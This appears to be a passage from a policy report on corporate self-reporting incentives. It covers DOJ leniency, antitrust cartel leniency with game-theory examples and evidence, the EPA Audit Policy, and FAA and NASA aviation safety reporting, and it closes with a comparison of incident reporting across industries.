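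Enforcement priorities also affect whether a company chooses to come forward. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, and guidelines issued that June directed prosecutors towards serious bribery and away from routine business courtesies. A company that finds small payments for such courtesies may reasonably think that prosecutors would not pursue them. Other companies face a greater risk than before. On October 1, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities*, the department told prosecutors making charging decisions in corporate fraud cases to give great weight to whether a case involves government programmes, national security or immigration offences. A company that stays silent also has to consider that priorities could change under the next administration while the government can still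 prosecute.

The department's main promise is that companies can now predict how it will treat them. Prosecutors must tell a company as soon as practicable whether its report qualifies. When they settle a case, they must explain in the agreement why the company earned the cooperation credit it did. They must also consider the company's size and finances, so a small firm need not do as much as a multinational. Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, warned in March 2026 that prosecutors "will not hesitate" to pursue companies that don't come forward and the individuals involved.

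These measures reduce doubt about the promise, but they do less to limit lawsuits, legal fees or fines from other agencies, which made up most of the costs for both Bosch and Extreme Networks.

It is also unclear whether every office will apply the policy the same way. Depending on the case, approval can come from a division head in Washington, a local US attorney or both. Covington asks whether the National Security Division will still treat high profits and senior managers' involvement as aggravating factors, as its old policy did. A commentator in The Washington Times (2026) wondered whether some offices would try to become known as friendlier places to report. However, MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations* describes a memo directing the newest division, created in April 2026, to follow the department's general policies on corporate enforcement.

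A company that reports today also can't be sure which terms prosecutors will apply when its case ends. Extreme Networks reported in 2022 and benefited from rules written in 2026. Covington notes that the Criminal Division has usually extended the benefit of a new policy to companies that reported before it took effect. That practice helps companies when the terms improve, but terms can also get worse, as they did for the near-miss discount in March 2026.

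## How well does leniency work against cartels?

The Antitrust Division has offered leniency since 1978, far longer than the rest of the Justice Department, but hardly any company applied in the first fifteen years. Spagnolo, in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, attributes this to the program's terms. Prosecutors kept wide discretion over who would benefit, so a company that confessed to price-fixing could not know what it would get in return, and companies could not apply once an investigation had begun.

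The 1993 revision made amnesty automatic for the first member to report a cartel that nobody was investigating. The first to report could also qualify after an investigation had begun, as long as prosecutors did not yet have enough evidence to convict. The revision also protected the company's directors, officers and employees if they cooperated, so the managers who had fixed the prices no longer had a personal reason to block a report.

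Applications rose more than tenfold. In 2001 Scott Hammond, a senior official in the division, said that over the previous five years the programme had led to the detection and prosecution of more violations than all its other tools combined. But fines and prison terms also rose steeply in those years, which made immunity more valuable, so the new terms can't explain the whole increase.

The European Commission had a similar experience. Its 1996 programme offered to cut fines by 75 to 100 percent for a company that revealed a cartel before an inquiry, and by less for those that came later, but the size of the cut was uncertain. In 2002 the Commission made full immunity almost automatic for the first company to report an unknown cartel, and applications again rose about tenfold. The Commission still gives smaller reductions to companies that come second or third with useful evidence. It cannot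 imprison anyone, so it has no equivalent of the leniency that US prosecutors have offered individuals since 1994.

### The US rules in force

The US Department of Justice's *7-3.000*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors, sets out the current US leniency terms. Type A leniency is for a company that reports before the department's Antitrust Division has begun an investigation or heard about the cartel from anyone else. Type B is for the first company to qualify after that point, if the division doesn't yet have evidence likely to convict it and decides that leniency would not be unfair to others. Both types exclude a company that coerced others into the cartel or was clearly its leader. Type A protects current staff who cooperate, but under Type B the division can choose whether to protect them.

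A company that has just found suspicious emails rarely knows the full story, so it can ask for a marker, which holds its place in line while it investigates. Its lawyers have to name the company, identify the product or industry, and say that they have found some indication of a criminal antitrust violation. Nobody else can get a marker for the same conspiracy in the meantime. If the company then supplies enough information, it receives a conditional leniency letter. The final letter normally comes only after the division has finished prosecuting the other conspirators, which can take years.

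In April 2022 the US Department of Justice began requiring leniency applicants to report promptly after discovering the violation and to take steps to prevent another. The deadline stops a company from waiting until a rival seems about to confess, but it also gives a company that has already waited a year less reason to come forward. The near-miss resolutions in the department's general policy don't cover antitrust cases, and a company that reports a cartel but doesn't meet the leniency conditions is not eligible for a declination.

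### Why fear of a partner produces reports

A company acting alone reports only if the government is likely enough to catch it, but a cartel member also has to consider whether another member will confess first.

Suppose two firms have colluded to fix prices, and each must decide whether to report without knowing the other's choice. If neither reports, the government has a 10 percent chance of finding the cartel, in which case each firm would pay $130 million in fines and damages. The first firm to report pays no fine but still owes $40 million in damages and cooperation costs. The other firm pays $150 million, because US law shifts some of the immune firm's damages onto the other cartel members. If both report, each has an even chance of being first. The table shows each firm's average cost in millions of dollars.

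| | Firm B stays silent | Firm B reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A stays silent** | A: 13, B: 13 | A: 150, B: 40 |
| **Firm A reports** | A: 40, B: 150 | A: 95, B: 95 |

If firm A is sure that B will stay silent, it should stay silent too, since 13 is less than 40. If it is sure that B will report, it should report, since 95 is less than 150. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on whether the firms trust each other to stay silent.

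Let q be the probability, in A's view, that B will report. Silence costs A 13 + 137q on average and reporting costs it 40 + 55q, so A should report if q is above about 33 percent. Without a partner who might report, A would report only if the detection probability were above 31 percent (40 divided by 130), three times what it is here. Even if the government could not find the cartel unaided, A should report if q were above 42 percent.

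Firm B is making the same calculation about A, so each firm's doubts can increase the other's. Even a false rumour that B has hired criminal lawyers may be enough to send A to the division.

Larger cartels are more fragile. Suppose the costs are the same but the cartel has six members, and A thinks each of the other five has only a 10 percent chance of reporting. Staying silent then costs A about $69 million on average, while reporting costs about $64 million.

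If a raid raises the chance of conviction from 10 to 50 percent, joint silence costs each firm $65 million on average, and reporting becomes cheaper whatever the other firm does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game theory example in which two suspects each do better by confessing, but both would be better off if neither did. It helps explain why opening the US programme to companies already under investigation mattered.

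Expected profits discourage reporting. If the cartel would bring each firm another $30 million as long as both kept quiet, A should report only if it thinks the chance that B will report is above about 51 percent. The cartels that are still making the most money are therefore the hardest to break. A discount for the second firm to report also weakens the incentive to report first. If it saved that firm half of a $100 million fine, A's threshold would rise from 33 to 47 percent. The EU's reductions for later applicants help it prove cases but somewhat weaken this incentive.

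All of this requires partners who hold evidence against one another, and it is not obvious that AI developers have any.

### The damages that immunity leaves in place

An antitrust agency that waives its own penalty can't also waive the claims of customers who paid too much. US law entitles those customers to three times their loss, and each cartel member can be liable to the other members' customers as well as its own. A company that confessed to prosecutors gave all of them a reason to sue it.

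Congress reduced this risk in 2004 with the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act (ACPERA). A company with leniency owes only the actual damage from its own sales, plus the claimants' legal costs, if it helps the claimants with their case. The other cartel members remain liable for the rest. The act also raised the maximum prison term for price-fixing to ten years. The damages provisions were originally temporary, and Congress made them permanent in 2020.

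In the two-firm example, suppose each firm overcharged its customers by $10 million. Tripling the $20 million total gives claims of $60 million. Without ACPERA, if the firms shared the bill equally, the firm with immunity would pay $30 million in damages. With ACPERA, it would pay $10 million and its partner would pay $50 million. This lowers the threshold at which A should report from 57 to 33 percent. ACPERA therefore gives each firm more reason to report first, since it reduces what the firm with immunity pays and increases what its partner pays.

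In the EU, customers can recover their actual loss but not a multiple of it. A 2014 directive on damages makes a company with immunity liable only for the losses of its own direct and indirect customers or suppliers, unless other victims can't get full compensation from the rest of the cartel. If the other members are insolvent, the immune company may therefore have to pay their share. The directive also prevents courts from ordering the disclosure of the statements companies make when they apply for leniency.

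### Can leniency make collusion cheaper?

Motta and Polo (2003), in *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*, show how leniency may also encourage firms to join cartels, since they can expect a reduced fine if they later cooperate. In their model, an authority with a fixed budget reviews some industries each year. If a firm in a cartel confesses during a review, the authority convicts the members at once. Otherwise it must go on to a second stage, in which it may fail to prove its case. Every firm that cooperates gets the reduced fine, whether or not it was first.

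Suppose the authority has a 20 percent chance of reviewing an industry each year and, without a confession, proves a cartel half the time. If each member's fine is $100 million, each expects to pay $10 million a year. If they can confess once a review begins and pay $30 million each, they expect to pay only $6 million. Members may even agree in advance to collude, confess when the authority arrives, and resume when it leaves.

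Leniency also speeds up cases, so firms stop colluding sooner and the authority can move staff from proving old cases to opening new ones. If the authority could then review 40 percent of industries, the expected payment in the example would rise to $12 million, more than without leniency. Motta and Polo conclude that this benefit outweighs the lower fines when an authority has limited resources. An authority with enough resources to prevent collusion through inspections and full fines should not offer leniency, and one with very few resources would gain nothing from it. For example, if the authority could prove only one cartel in five, a firm under review that stayed silent would pay $20 million on average, and few firms would pay $30 million to confess.

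Motta and Polo also find that leniency has no effect unless companies can use it after an investigation has begun, and that restricting it to the first applicant makes it less useful. Both results conflict with the thinking behind the US programme. Spagnolo attributes them to the assumption that a firm that leaves the cartel by cutting its price no longer risks conviction for its earlier part in it. If the firm does still face that risk, it benefits from immunity and does best to report when it starts undercutting the others. Reports can then come before any investigation, and limiting immunity to the first firm to report makes it riskier for cartel members to trust one another.

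In Spagnolo's work, members can use leniency to enforce a cartel by threatening to report anyone who cheats. Suppose two builders agree which of them will win a large public contract, but the chosen loser underbids its partner. The partner can retaliate by reporting the agreement, at little cost to itself. Under many procurement rules, the auction is then cancelled and rerun, so the cheat can't protect itself by reporting first and keeping the contract. Without leniency, the threat would be less believable because the partner would have to pay a full fine to carry it out.

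Paying the first firm that reports would avoid this problem. In Spagnolo's *Divide et Impera*, the reward comes from the other members' fines. In the two-firm example, a firm that received $50 million from its partner's fine would end up $10 million ahead if it alone reported, compared with an average loss of $13 million if both stayed silent. Each firm would report regardless of what it expected the other to do, and firms that foresaw this would never form the cartel. In theory, large enough rewards could deter every cartel without any government inspections. The members couldn't profit by taking turns confessing as long as the reward was smaller than the others' total fines.

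Motta and Polo consider rewards for colluding firms politically unrealistic in most places. The theory also depends on the authority making few mistakes. A firm that could earn $50 million by describing a legitimate joint venture as a cartel may try it, so the authority would have to check the evidence carefully and punish false reports.

### How to count cartels that nobody has caught

Convictions could rise because the authority is catching a larger share of cartels or because firms are forming more of them, so a rise in convictions doesn't prove that leniency works. Spagnolo notes that a programme would produce no convictions if it deterred every cartel.

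Economists can still look at how the number of discoveries changes over time, because an early peak is a sign of better detection and a large enough fall afterwards is a sign of deterrence. Suppose there are 200 active cartels. Each year the authority finds 20 of them, another 20 collapse unnoticed, and firms form 40 new ones, so the total stays the same. A new policy then doubles the authority's chance of finding each cartel from 10 to 20 percent. It finds 40 in the first year, but the number of active cartels begins to fall. If firms kept forming 40 a year, discoveries would settle at about 27. If discoveries instead fall back to 20, firms must be forming only about 30 a year.

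In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) used a model of this kind to study 222 US cartel cases from 1985 to 2005. Discoveries peaked after the 1993 revision and then fell back, and his statistical tests are consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. This inference assumes that little else changed at the same time. But US prosecutors had begun pursuing international cartels in about 1991, and penalties rose during the 1990s, so some of the peak may reflect more aggressive enforcement.

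A longer US record gives weaker support for leniency. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) covers 524 cartels that the Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. Those with known dates lasted a little over six years on average. The statistical analysis excluded bid-rigging and used the 247 cases with enough data. It found that the stronger amnesty policy had no significant effect on when cartels broke up, but had some association with fewer new ones. The sample depends on which cartels prosecutors chose to pursue, and their priorities changed over the fifty years, which could hide a real effect or create a false one.

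*An empirical study of the European corporate leniency program* (Brenner, 2009) examined 61 cartels from 1990 to 2003. The European Commission's 1996 leniency programme shortened investigations by about a year and a half, and the Commission learned more about how the cartels had worked. Brenner found no evidence that the programme destabilized cartels. This result may reflect the 1996 terms more than leniency in general, since most of his cases came before the Commission offered near-automatic immunity.

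The duration of the cartels that authorities catch is another clue to whether a leniency policy works. When a better policy begins, the least stable cartels collapse at once and never appear in the records. The authority then catches the more stable cartels that survived, so the average duration rises. Later, if the policy works, cartels don't last as long and the average falls.

Borrell, García and colleagues (2024), in *Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability*, looked for this pattern in 227 cases from the European Commission and the Spanish competition authority. The EU introduced leniency in 1996 and Spain in 2008, so each jurisdiction's cartels could serve as a comparison group for the other's. Detected cartels lasted about 98 percent longer in the short run and about 57 percent less long in the long run, which fits the theory well. The comparison makes this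 stronger evidence than a before-and-after study, although cartels large enough to affect trade between EU countries may differ from purely Spanish ones. We also can't tell from it whether leniency helped the most secretive cartels survive. Borrell and colleagues found weak evidence that investigations became longer, the opposite of Brenner's result, and suggest this was because authorities had more evidence to work through.

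The same data show that both authorities came to depend heavily on applicants. Of the 104 EU cases that fell under the programme, 75 began with a leniency application, as did 23 of the 27 Spanish cases. As with other self-reports, the authorities might have found some of these cartels anyway.

Gärtner and Zhou (2012), in *Is There Really a Race to the Enforcer's Door?*, studied European Commission decisions over 16 years and found that companies often applied for leniency long after their cartel had collapsed. The two-firm example would predict this for cartels with no profits left to protect. Such reports allow the authority to punish past collusion and customers to claim damages, but they come too late to spare customers the cartel's prices.

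### What happens in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the problem of hidden cartels because researchers can see every cartel that forms. *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), by Bigoni, Fridolfsson, Le Coq and Spagnolo, reports one of the best known. Paired participants set prices as rival sellers over many rounds. They could discuss prices first, which counted as forming a cartel and exposed them to a fine, and either of them could report the cartel.

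Fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised prices in those that formed, partly because participants used reports to punish partners who had cheated. Leniency deterred more cartels, but the ones that remained were more stable. When the first to report received a reward, prices fell to about the competitive level. These results support both sides of the theoretical debate, since they suggest that leniency prevents some cartels and may strengthen others. They also suggest that rewards work better than immunity.

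In a later experiment, *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence*, the same team found that a large fine deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of detecting them. Leniency made the effect stronger. With no risk of detection by the authority, the participants could only have feared each other, as in the two-firm example.

The participants played for small sums, though, and did not risk prison or their careers. Members of a real cartel may also have met for years and may know each other well enough to judge who will report the cartel.

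### Why companies stopped applying

In the countries that the OECD surveys each year, the average number of leniency applications per jurisdiction fell from 12 in 2015 to 4.4 in 2020, according to Competition Policy International (2022). Applications then partly recovered. OECD (2025) counted 383 in 2023, the most since 2016, but the number fell by 20 percent the following year.

The table converts the yearly changes reported in *A Decade of OECD Competition Trends*, a later OECD report, into an index where 2015 is 100. Dawn raids are surprise searches of companies' premises. The figures for applications and raids exclude the United States.

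| Year | Leniency applications | Dawn raids in cartel cases | New cartel investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2019 | 67 | 117 | 92 |
| 2020 | 36 | 42 | 73 |
| 2021 | 41 | 89 | 66 |
| 2022 | 50 | 83 | 73 |
| 2023 | 79 | 72 | 70 |
| 2024 | 63 | 71 | 84 |

One suspected cause of the decline in leniency applications is weaker detection, because authorities that came to rely on confessions may have moved their investigators to other work. This fits what happened in 2020, when the pandemic stopped most raids and applications fell by almost half. It fits the earlier decline less well, since applications fell by a third between 2015 and 2019 while raids increased and investigations fell only slightly. In 2023 applications rose by 58 percent even though both raids and investigations declined. A shortage of raids is clearly not the whole explanation, but these comparisons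 can't settle the matter, because companies may react to enforcement only after a delay and some investigations begin with an application.

Private lawsuits are a more plausible cause of the decline before 2020. EU countries were putting the 2014 damages directive into effect during those years, which made it easier for customers to sue. The directive limits what a company with immunity owes, but not what later applicants owe, and no applicant can be certain of coming first. But customers could still sue in 2023, when applications were more than double their 2020 level, so lawsuits may have reduced the number of applications without explaining why it fell and then recovered.

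Companies in international cartels also have more authorities to satisfy. By 2024, 61 of the 66 jurisdictions in the OECD's data had leniency programmes, ten more than a decade earlier. A company that confesses in one country may have to apply in every other country where the cartel operated, because immunity in one doesn't bind prosecutors in another. If it had an independent 80 percent chance of being first in each of five jurisdictions, it would have only a 33 percent chance of immunity in all five. This would discourage reports of global cartels much more than local ones. The OECD's totals don't separate the two, so they can't be used to test this idea. Adding ten programmes over ten years also seems too gradual to explain a fall of two-thirds in five years.

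Leniency applications may have fallen because there were fewer cartels to report. Several authorities imposed record fines between 2016 and 2018, which may have deterred new cartels. A new leniency programme also often brings in a backlog of old cases before applications settle at a lower level. The OECD lists both explanations but has no measure of deterrence to test them with. If deterrence were the main cause, the decline would be good news and the 2023 rebound would be less welcome.

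Authorities now rely on leniency applicants less than the earlier European cases suggest. According to the *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026), which covers other antitrust violations as well as cartels, leniency applicants prompted 11 percent of enforcement actions in 2025, compared with 32 percent for complaints and 25 percent for authorities' own initiatives. The law firm A&O Shearman counted 26 decisions that year in cases that began with a leniency application, up from 21 in 2024. In 2019, the OECD recommended that authorities combine leniency with active detection, for example by searching procurement data for suspicious bids.

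### Paying employees to report first

The United States has begun to offer rewards, though to individuals rather than to colluding firms as in Spagnolo's model. In 2025 the Antitrust Division and the US Postal Service started a programme for people who report antitrust crimes connected with the mail. If the case brings in at least $1 million in fines or other recoveries, the informant may receive 15 to 30 percent of the money.

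The first whistleblower award, of $1 million, came on January 29, 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*. The informant had exposed bid-rigging on an online auction site for used cars. Staff at the site gave another company access to rival buyers' confidential bids, agreed with that company on the most either would bid, and later placed fake bids to push up prices when they resold the cars. EBLOCK bought the site's owner in November 2020 but did not immediately end the scheme, which continued until February 2022. It agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. The award was about 30 percent of that fine, the top of the range for such awards.

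A buyer that discovers cartel conduct at a company it is acquiring can now expect a declination, but only if it meets the leniency conditions and reports the conduct before the deal closes.

Whistleblower awards bring every employee who knows about a cartel into the race to report it first. Spagnolo describes a model by Aubert, Kovacic and Rey in which a colluding firm has to pay each such employee enough to stay quiet. With a $100 million fine, an informant could hope for at least $15 million. If ten employees knew, matching that sum for all of them would cost the firm $150 million, more than the fine. In practice, many would keep quiet for less, since an award is uncertain and people who report their employers often struggle to find work afterwards. The model also predicts that honest firms may avoid useful cooperation with competitors because an employee could mistake it for collusion.

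If an employee reports first, the company can't get Type A leniency, and the antitrust policy doesn't offer the 120-day period that other companies get after an internal complaint. The company might still qualify under Type B, but its managers' protection would be less certain. Omeed Assefi, then the division's deputy head, said when he announced the award that "the race is faster now".

According to Mondaq (2026), Assefi had described "a frenzy of people coming forward" even before the first payment. A&O Shearman suggests that the threat of such reports may push more companies to seek leniency themselves. One award and an official's description are too little evidence to tell whether that is happening, and the OECD's application figures exclude the United States, so they can't settle it either.

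## Do environmental and aviation regulators learn more when they forgive?

Antitrust prosecutors want confessions so that they can punish cartels and deter new ones. Regulators of pollution and aviation also want to find hazards in time to remove them, so a report can be useful even if nobody pays a fine. The US EPA and Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have offered forgiveness for decades, and their experience gives some idea of what people and companies will report in return.

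### What the EPA waives and what it keeps

An EPA civil penalty usually has two parts. One takes back the company's economic benefit, meaning what it gained by breaking the rule, such as the money it saved by putting off the purchase of a filter. The other, the gravity-based penalty, punishes the violation according to its seriousness. Under its Audit Policy, which dates from 1995, the EPA waives the whole gravity-based penalty for a company that meets nine conditions:

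- It found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system.
- It did not find the violation through monitoring, sampling or auditing that the law required.
- It told the EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery.
- It did so before a regulator would probably have found the violation, whether unaided or from a tip.
- It corrected the violation and repaired any damage, in most cases within 60 days.
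- It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
- It had not committed the same or a closely related violation at that facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its facilities in the past five.
- The violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an order or settlement.
- It cooperated.

A company that meets every condition except the first, perhaps because it came across the violation by chance, gets 75 percent off instead.

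The 21 days start when any officer, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred, so the period can begin with a shift worker's discovery, before any manager hears of it. The 21-day rule is stricter than the Justice Department's "reasonably prompt" standard, but a company can more easily tell whether it has met it.

The EPA can still collect the economic benefit a company gained by violating the rules, though it may waive a trivial amount. EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), which sets out the revised policy, explains that companies have a reason to comply on time if they expect to lose that gain, and that recovering it stops violators from undercutting competitors that obeyed the law. Disgorgement serves the same purposes in criminal cases.

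The EPA also generally does not recommend prosecuting a company that meets the last eight conditions, unless its officials took part in the violation, concealed it or deliberately ignored it. This policy does not protect the employees responsible. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it generally gives no self-disclosure credit for a report made only to the EPA.

### Why most disclosed violations are minor

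About 670 organizations had used the policy by October 1999. Kirkland's *EPA to Increase Review of Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Violations* puts the total since 1995 at more than 10,000 entities and nearly 28,000 facilities. About 55 percent of the violations fell under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires businesses to tell the authorities about hazardous chemicals they store or release. Many violations of that law are missing or late forms. Firefighters may badly need such a form when a warehouse burns, but failing to file it does not itself cause pollution.

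Pfaff and Sanchirico examined the policy's record in 2004 and concluded that the typical disclosed violation was minor. They suspected that companies were withholding significant violations because the policy offered them a poor bargain, according to *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007).

The penalty rules make this plausible. Suppose one factory saved $1,000 by not filing a form and faces a gravity-based penalty of $50,000. Another saved $2 million by not installing pollution controls and faces a gravity-based penalty of $1 million. Both would qualify for a full waiver of the gravity-based penalty if they reported. Leaving other costs aside, the first factory pays at most $1,000 if it reports and $51,000 if inspectors catch it, so it should report if it thinks its chance of being caught is above about 2 percent. The second pays $2 million if it reports and $3 million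 if it is caught, so its threshold is about 67 percent. It would also have to install the controls soon after reporting, while a factory that stays silent can keep delaying that expense.

But minor violations could dominate the record even if companies hid nothing. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm and those that a company found through legally required monitoring. The law requires large factories to measure many of their emissions, so the regulator may learn of an illegal release from a compulsory report, which doesn't count as a voluntary disclosure. Missing forms may also be more common than serious pollution. We can't tell from the record how much companies kept back.

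Companies did disclose some serious violations, including illegal shipments of hazardous waste and failures to install required air pollution equipment (Toffel and Short 2008, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*).

### Do inspections prompt the reports?

If companies report to escape a penalty, they should report more when they have reason to expect an inspection. Toffel and Short cite their earlier research, which found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced inspections or enforcement actions, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.

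The link between inspections and disclosure could have several explanations. After an inspection, managers may take the risk of enforcement more seriously and audit the rest of the site, which would give the regulator new information. They may also disclose whatever they expect the inspector to find on the next visit, which would mostly save the regulator time. Inspectors also tend to visit facilities with a history of problems, which have more to disclose in the first place.

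Separate research on companies found no evidence that inspections or enforcement actions increased use of the policy, so the evidence that enforcement pressure prompts disclosures is mixed. The research also found that large companies used the policy more than small ones, and that companies used it more for violations of reporting rules than for serious emissions.

Recent events provide a rough test. The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an advocacy group, found that the Justice Department filed 76 percent fewer civil lawsuits against polluters on the EPA's behalf in the first year of President Trump's second term than in President Biden's first year. Fish and Walkley (2026) report in *Client Notice EPA Memorandum* that in December 2025 the EPA told its enforcement staff to put compliance ahead of prolonged negotiation and aggressive enforcement.

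The number of disclosures hardly changed. EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025* reports 538 self-disclosures and audit agreements with new owners, covering 957 facilities. Thompson Hine's *Where Have All My Disclosed Violations Gone* (2022) reports an average of just over 540 electronic disclosures a year since 2016. The two counts may not cover exactly the same things, but they show no collapse.

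Enforcement may still matter. Fiscal 2025 ended in September, before the December memo, and companies may take a year or two to notice that lawsuits have become rare. The EPA also carried out more than 14,000 inspections, record reviews and other checks that year, so the chance of discovery may have fallen much less than the number of lawsuits. Companies were never likely to face a federal lawsuit over a missing form, so if pressure matters, the effect should appear first among serious violations, which the totals don't separate out. Lawyers still recommend the policy to clients, and ArentFox Schiff's *How EPA’s Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses* argues that the new approach emphasizes the policy's importance.

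### Do companies that report behave better afterwards?

The EPA hopes the policy will help prevent violations as well as reveal them. If a company that discloses one violation has really begun to audit itself, it should also prevent others, and inspectors can spend their time elsewhere.

Toffel and Short tested this on facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. They matched each facility that had disclosed a violation with non-disclosing facilities in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. The matched sample had 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed. They then compared how the two groups changed over the following years.

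The researchers measured performance by counting abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank, at the facilities that had to report them. These releases fell by 20 percent at facilities that had disclosed, relative to the comparison group. The average facility had 1.7 such releases a year beforehand, so the effect was about one fewer every three years. Inspections of the disclosing facilities fell by 17 percent.

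Abnormal releases and inspections each fell by 23 percent after disclosure at facilities with clean records, meaning no violations or enforcement actions in the year of disclosure or the two years before. Facilities with worse records showed no statistically significant improvement after disclosing, and inspectors did not visit them any less often.

After a disclosure, inspectors on average inspected a company less often, at least if they already had reason to trust it. This is some evidence against the earlier worry that an enforcer will search a company's whole business after a confession. Inspections fell even though the EPA promises no relief from them and a former EPA lawyer told Toffel and Short that staff tended to treat a disclosure as a "red flag".

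Disclosure may not have caused the drop in releases. A new environmental manager might start auditing, report what the audits find and replace old tanks, and the new tanks would reduce releases whether or not the company reported anything to the EPA. Matching on past records can't rule this out. The facilities also report their own releases, so some of the decline could reflect less complete reporting, although that seems unlikely for a company that has just volunteered a violation. The published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), likewise found that companies that disclosed improved their compliance and environmental performance, and concluded that they had earned the lighter scrutiny.

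Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* describes Short's finding that when companies have promised to police themselves, regulators get better results by watching them than by warning them. A regulator that stops visiting a company because it made a disclosure may weaken the self-policing that the disclosure was supposed to signal.

### Does anyone read the disclosures?

Since 2015 companies have sent most disclosures through an electronic system that handles routine cases automatically. It puts right-to-know violations that meet all nine conditions in Category 1 and everything else, including all violations of other environmental laws, in Category 2.

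The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Additional Internal Controls Would Improve the EPA's System for Electronic Disclosure* (2022) concluded that the agency could not be sure of spotting crimes or imminent hazards among the disclosures it received. Category 2 disclosures are the most likely to contain something serious, but according to Thompson Hine, half of the EPA's ten regional offices did not screen them.

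Automatic handling of disclosures saves money when a company has only forgotten to file a form. But a regulator that wants to learn about hazards has to pay someone to look for them, and it cannot tell from the number of disclosures it receives whether anyone has looked.

### Three ways to report in aviation

A pilot who climbs to the wrong altitude and corrects the error can report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA set up the system in the mid-1970s and has NASA run it. Pilots had reason to distrust a system run by the FAA, which could suspend their licences, whereas NASA has no power over them. NASA removes names from the reports and publishes what it learns from them about hazards.

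The FAA can't use the reports as evidence against the people who file them, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. It can still pursue a pilot if it learns of the error in another way, such as from radar records. But if the pilot filed a report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the pilot has no recent history of violations, the FAA will record the violation without imposing a fine or suspension.

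This protection works differently from leniency for companies. It applies even when the FAA already knows about the error, so a pilot who suspects that a controller noticed has a strong reason to file. For most pilots, filing a report takes only a few minutes and brings no lawsuits or lawyers' bills, so it is worthwhile even if the chance of punishment is small.

Airlines also run employee reporting schemes under the FAA's Aviation Safety Action Program. A committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union reviews each report and can recommend retraining or a change of procedure. The airline itself can report through the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, which is the closest of the three programs to the corporate leniency described in earlier sections. The FAA closes the case without a fine if the airline stops the violation immediately and adopts a lasting remedy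 that the FAA accepts.

| | NASA's reporting system | Airline employee programmes | FAA disclosure programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew | Employees of a participating airline | Airlines and other licensed companies |
| Who receives the report | NASA, which removes names | A committee that includes the FAA | The FAA |
| What the reporter gains | No fine or suspension | No FAA penalty, and usually no discipline by the employer | No fine |
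| Main exclusions | Crimes, accidents and deliberate violations | Crimes, drug or alcohol use, falsification, and deliberate disregard for safety | Deliberate violations, and those the FAA already knew about |

Wei and Heim (2026) report in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that NASA's system has received more than two million reports and revealed hazards that no other source did. They also credit the FAA with involving the industry early in the system's design.

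No one has shown how many accidents the reports prevented. Toffel and Short quote a 2004 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that neither the FAA nor NASA had a formal national programme for evaluating the system. The reports also can't be used to measure how often an error happens, because people choose whether to file them. A sudden rise in reports about one runway could mean that the runway has become more dangerous or that pilots have started talking about it.

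### Southwest Airlines and the missed inspections

In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed mandatory inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 Boeing 737s. The planes had made almost 60,000 flights without those inspections. To qualify for the disclosure programme, Southwest had to stop the violation at once, which meant keeping the planes on the ground until mechanics had checked them. Instead it flew them another 1,451 times over the next nine days, and it later found cracks in six of them.

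The FAA supervisor who oversaw Southwest's maintenance accepted the disclosure anyway and let the planes keep flying. Two FAA inspectors, Charalambe Boutris and Douglas Peters, objected and eventually took the matter to Congress. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine in March 2008, Congress held a hearing in April, and the FAA settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

The airline told the FAA about the missed inspections, as the programme requires, but an official then wrongly used the programme to close the case when it no longer met the conditions. The enforcer was too friendly, and the airline could expect forgiveness without fixing the problem.

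The Transportation Department's inspector general criticized the supervisor's overly close relationship with the airline. The office recommended that inspectors verify that airlines had fixed the causes of their violations and that a second official review each disclosure. When it audited the programme in 2014, it found that the FAA still did too little to check the remedies or look for wider risks in the disclosures. In 2009 it had similarly complained that the FAA lacked the national data to spot trends in the employee programmes. The EPA's inspector general found much the same weaknesses in 2022.

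### What nine industries require and what they forgive

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine US fields: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that few systems are intended for both learning from incidents and holding people accountable, because the two goals require opposite designs. Fields with both goals usually have a separate system for each, as aviation does.

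Compulsory reporting systems mostly cover events that have already caused serious harm. Airlines must report certain accidents to the FAA, and hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies. The reports usually go to a regulator that can act on them, and the organization filing one can rarely stay anonymous. Organizations that fail to report face penalties.

There is some evidence that such duties change behaviour. Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, found that state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10 percent on average, possibly because companies took more care.

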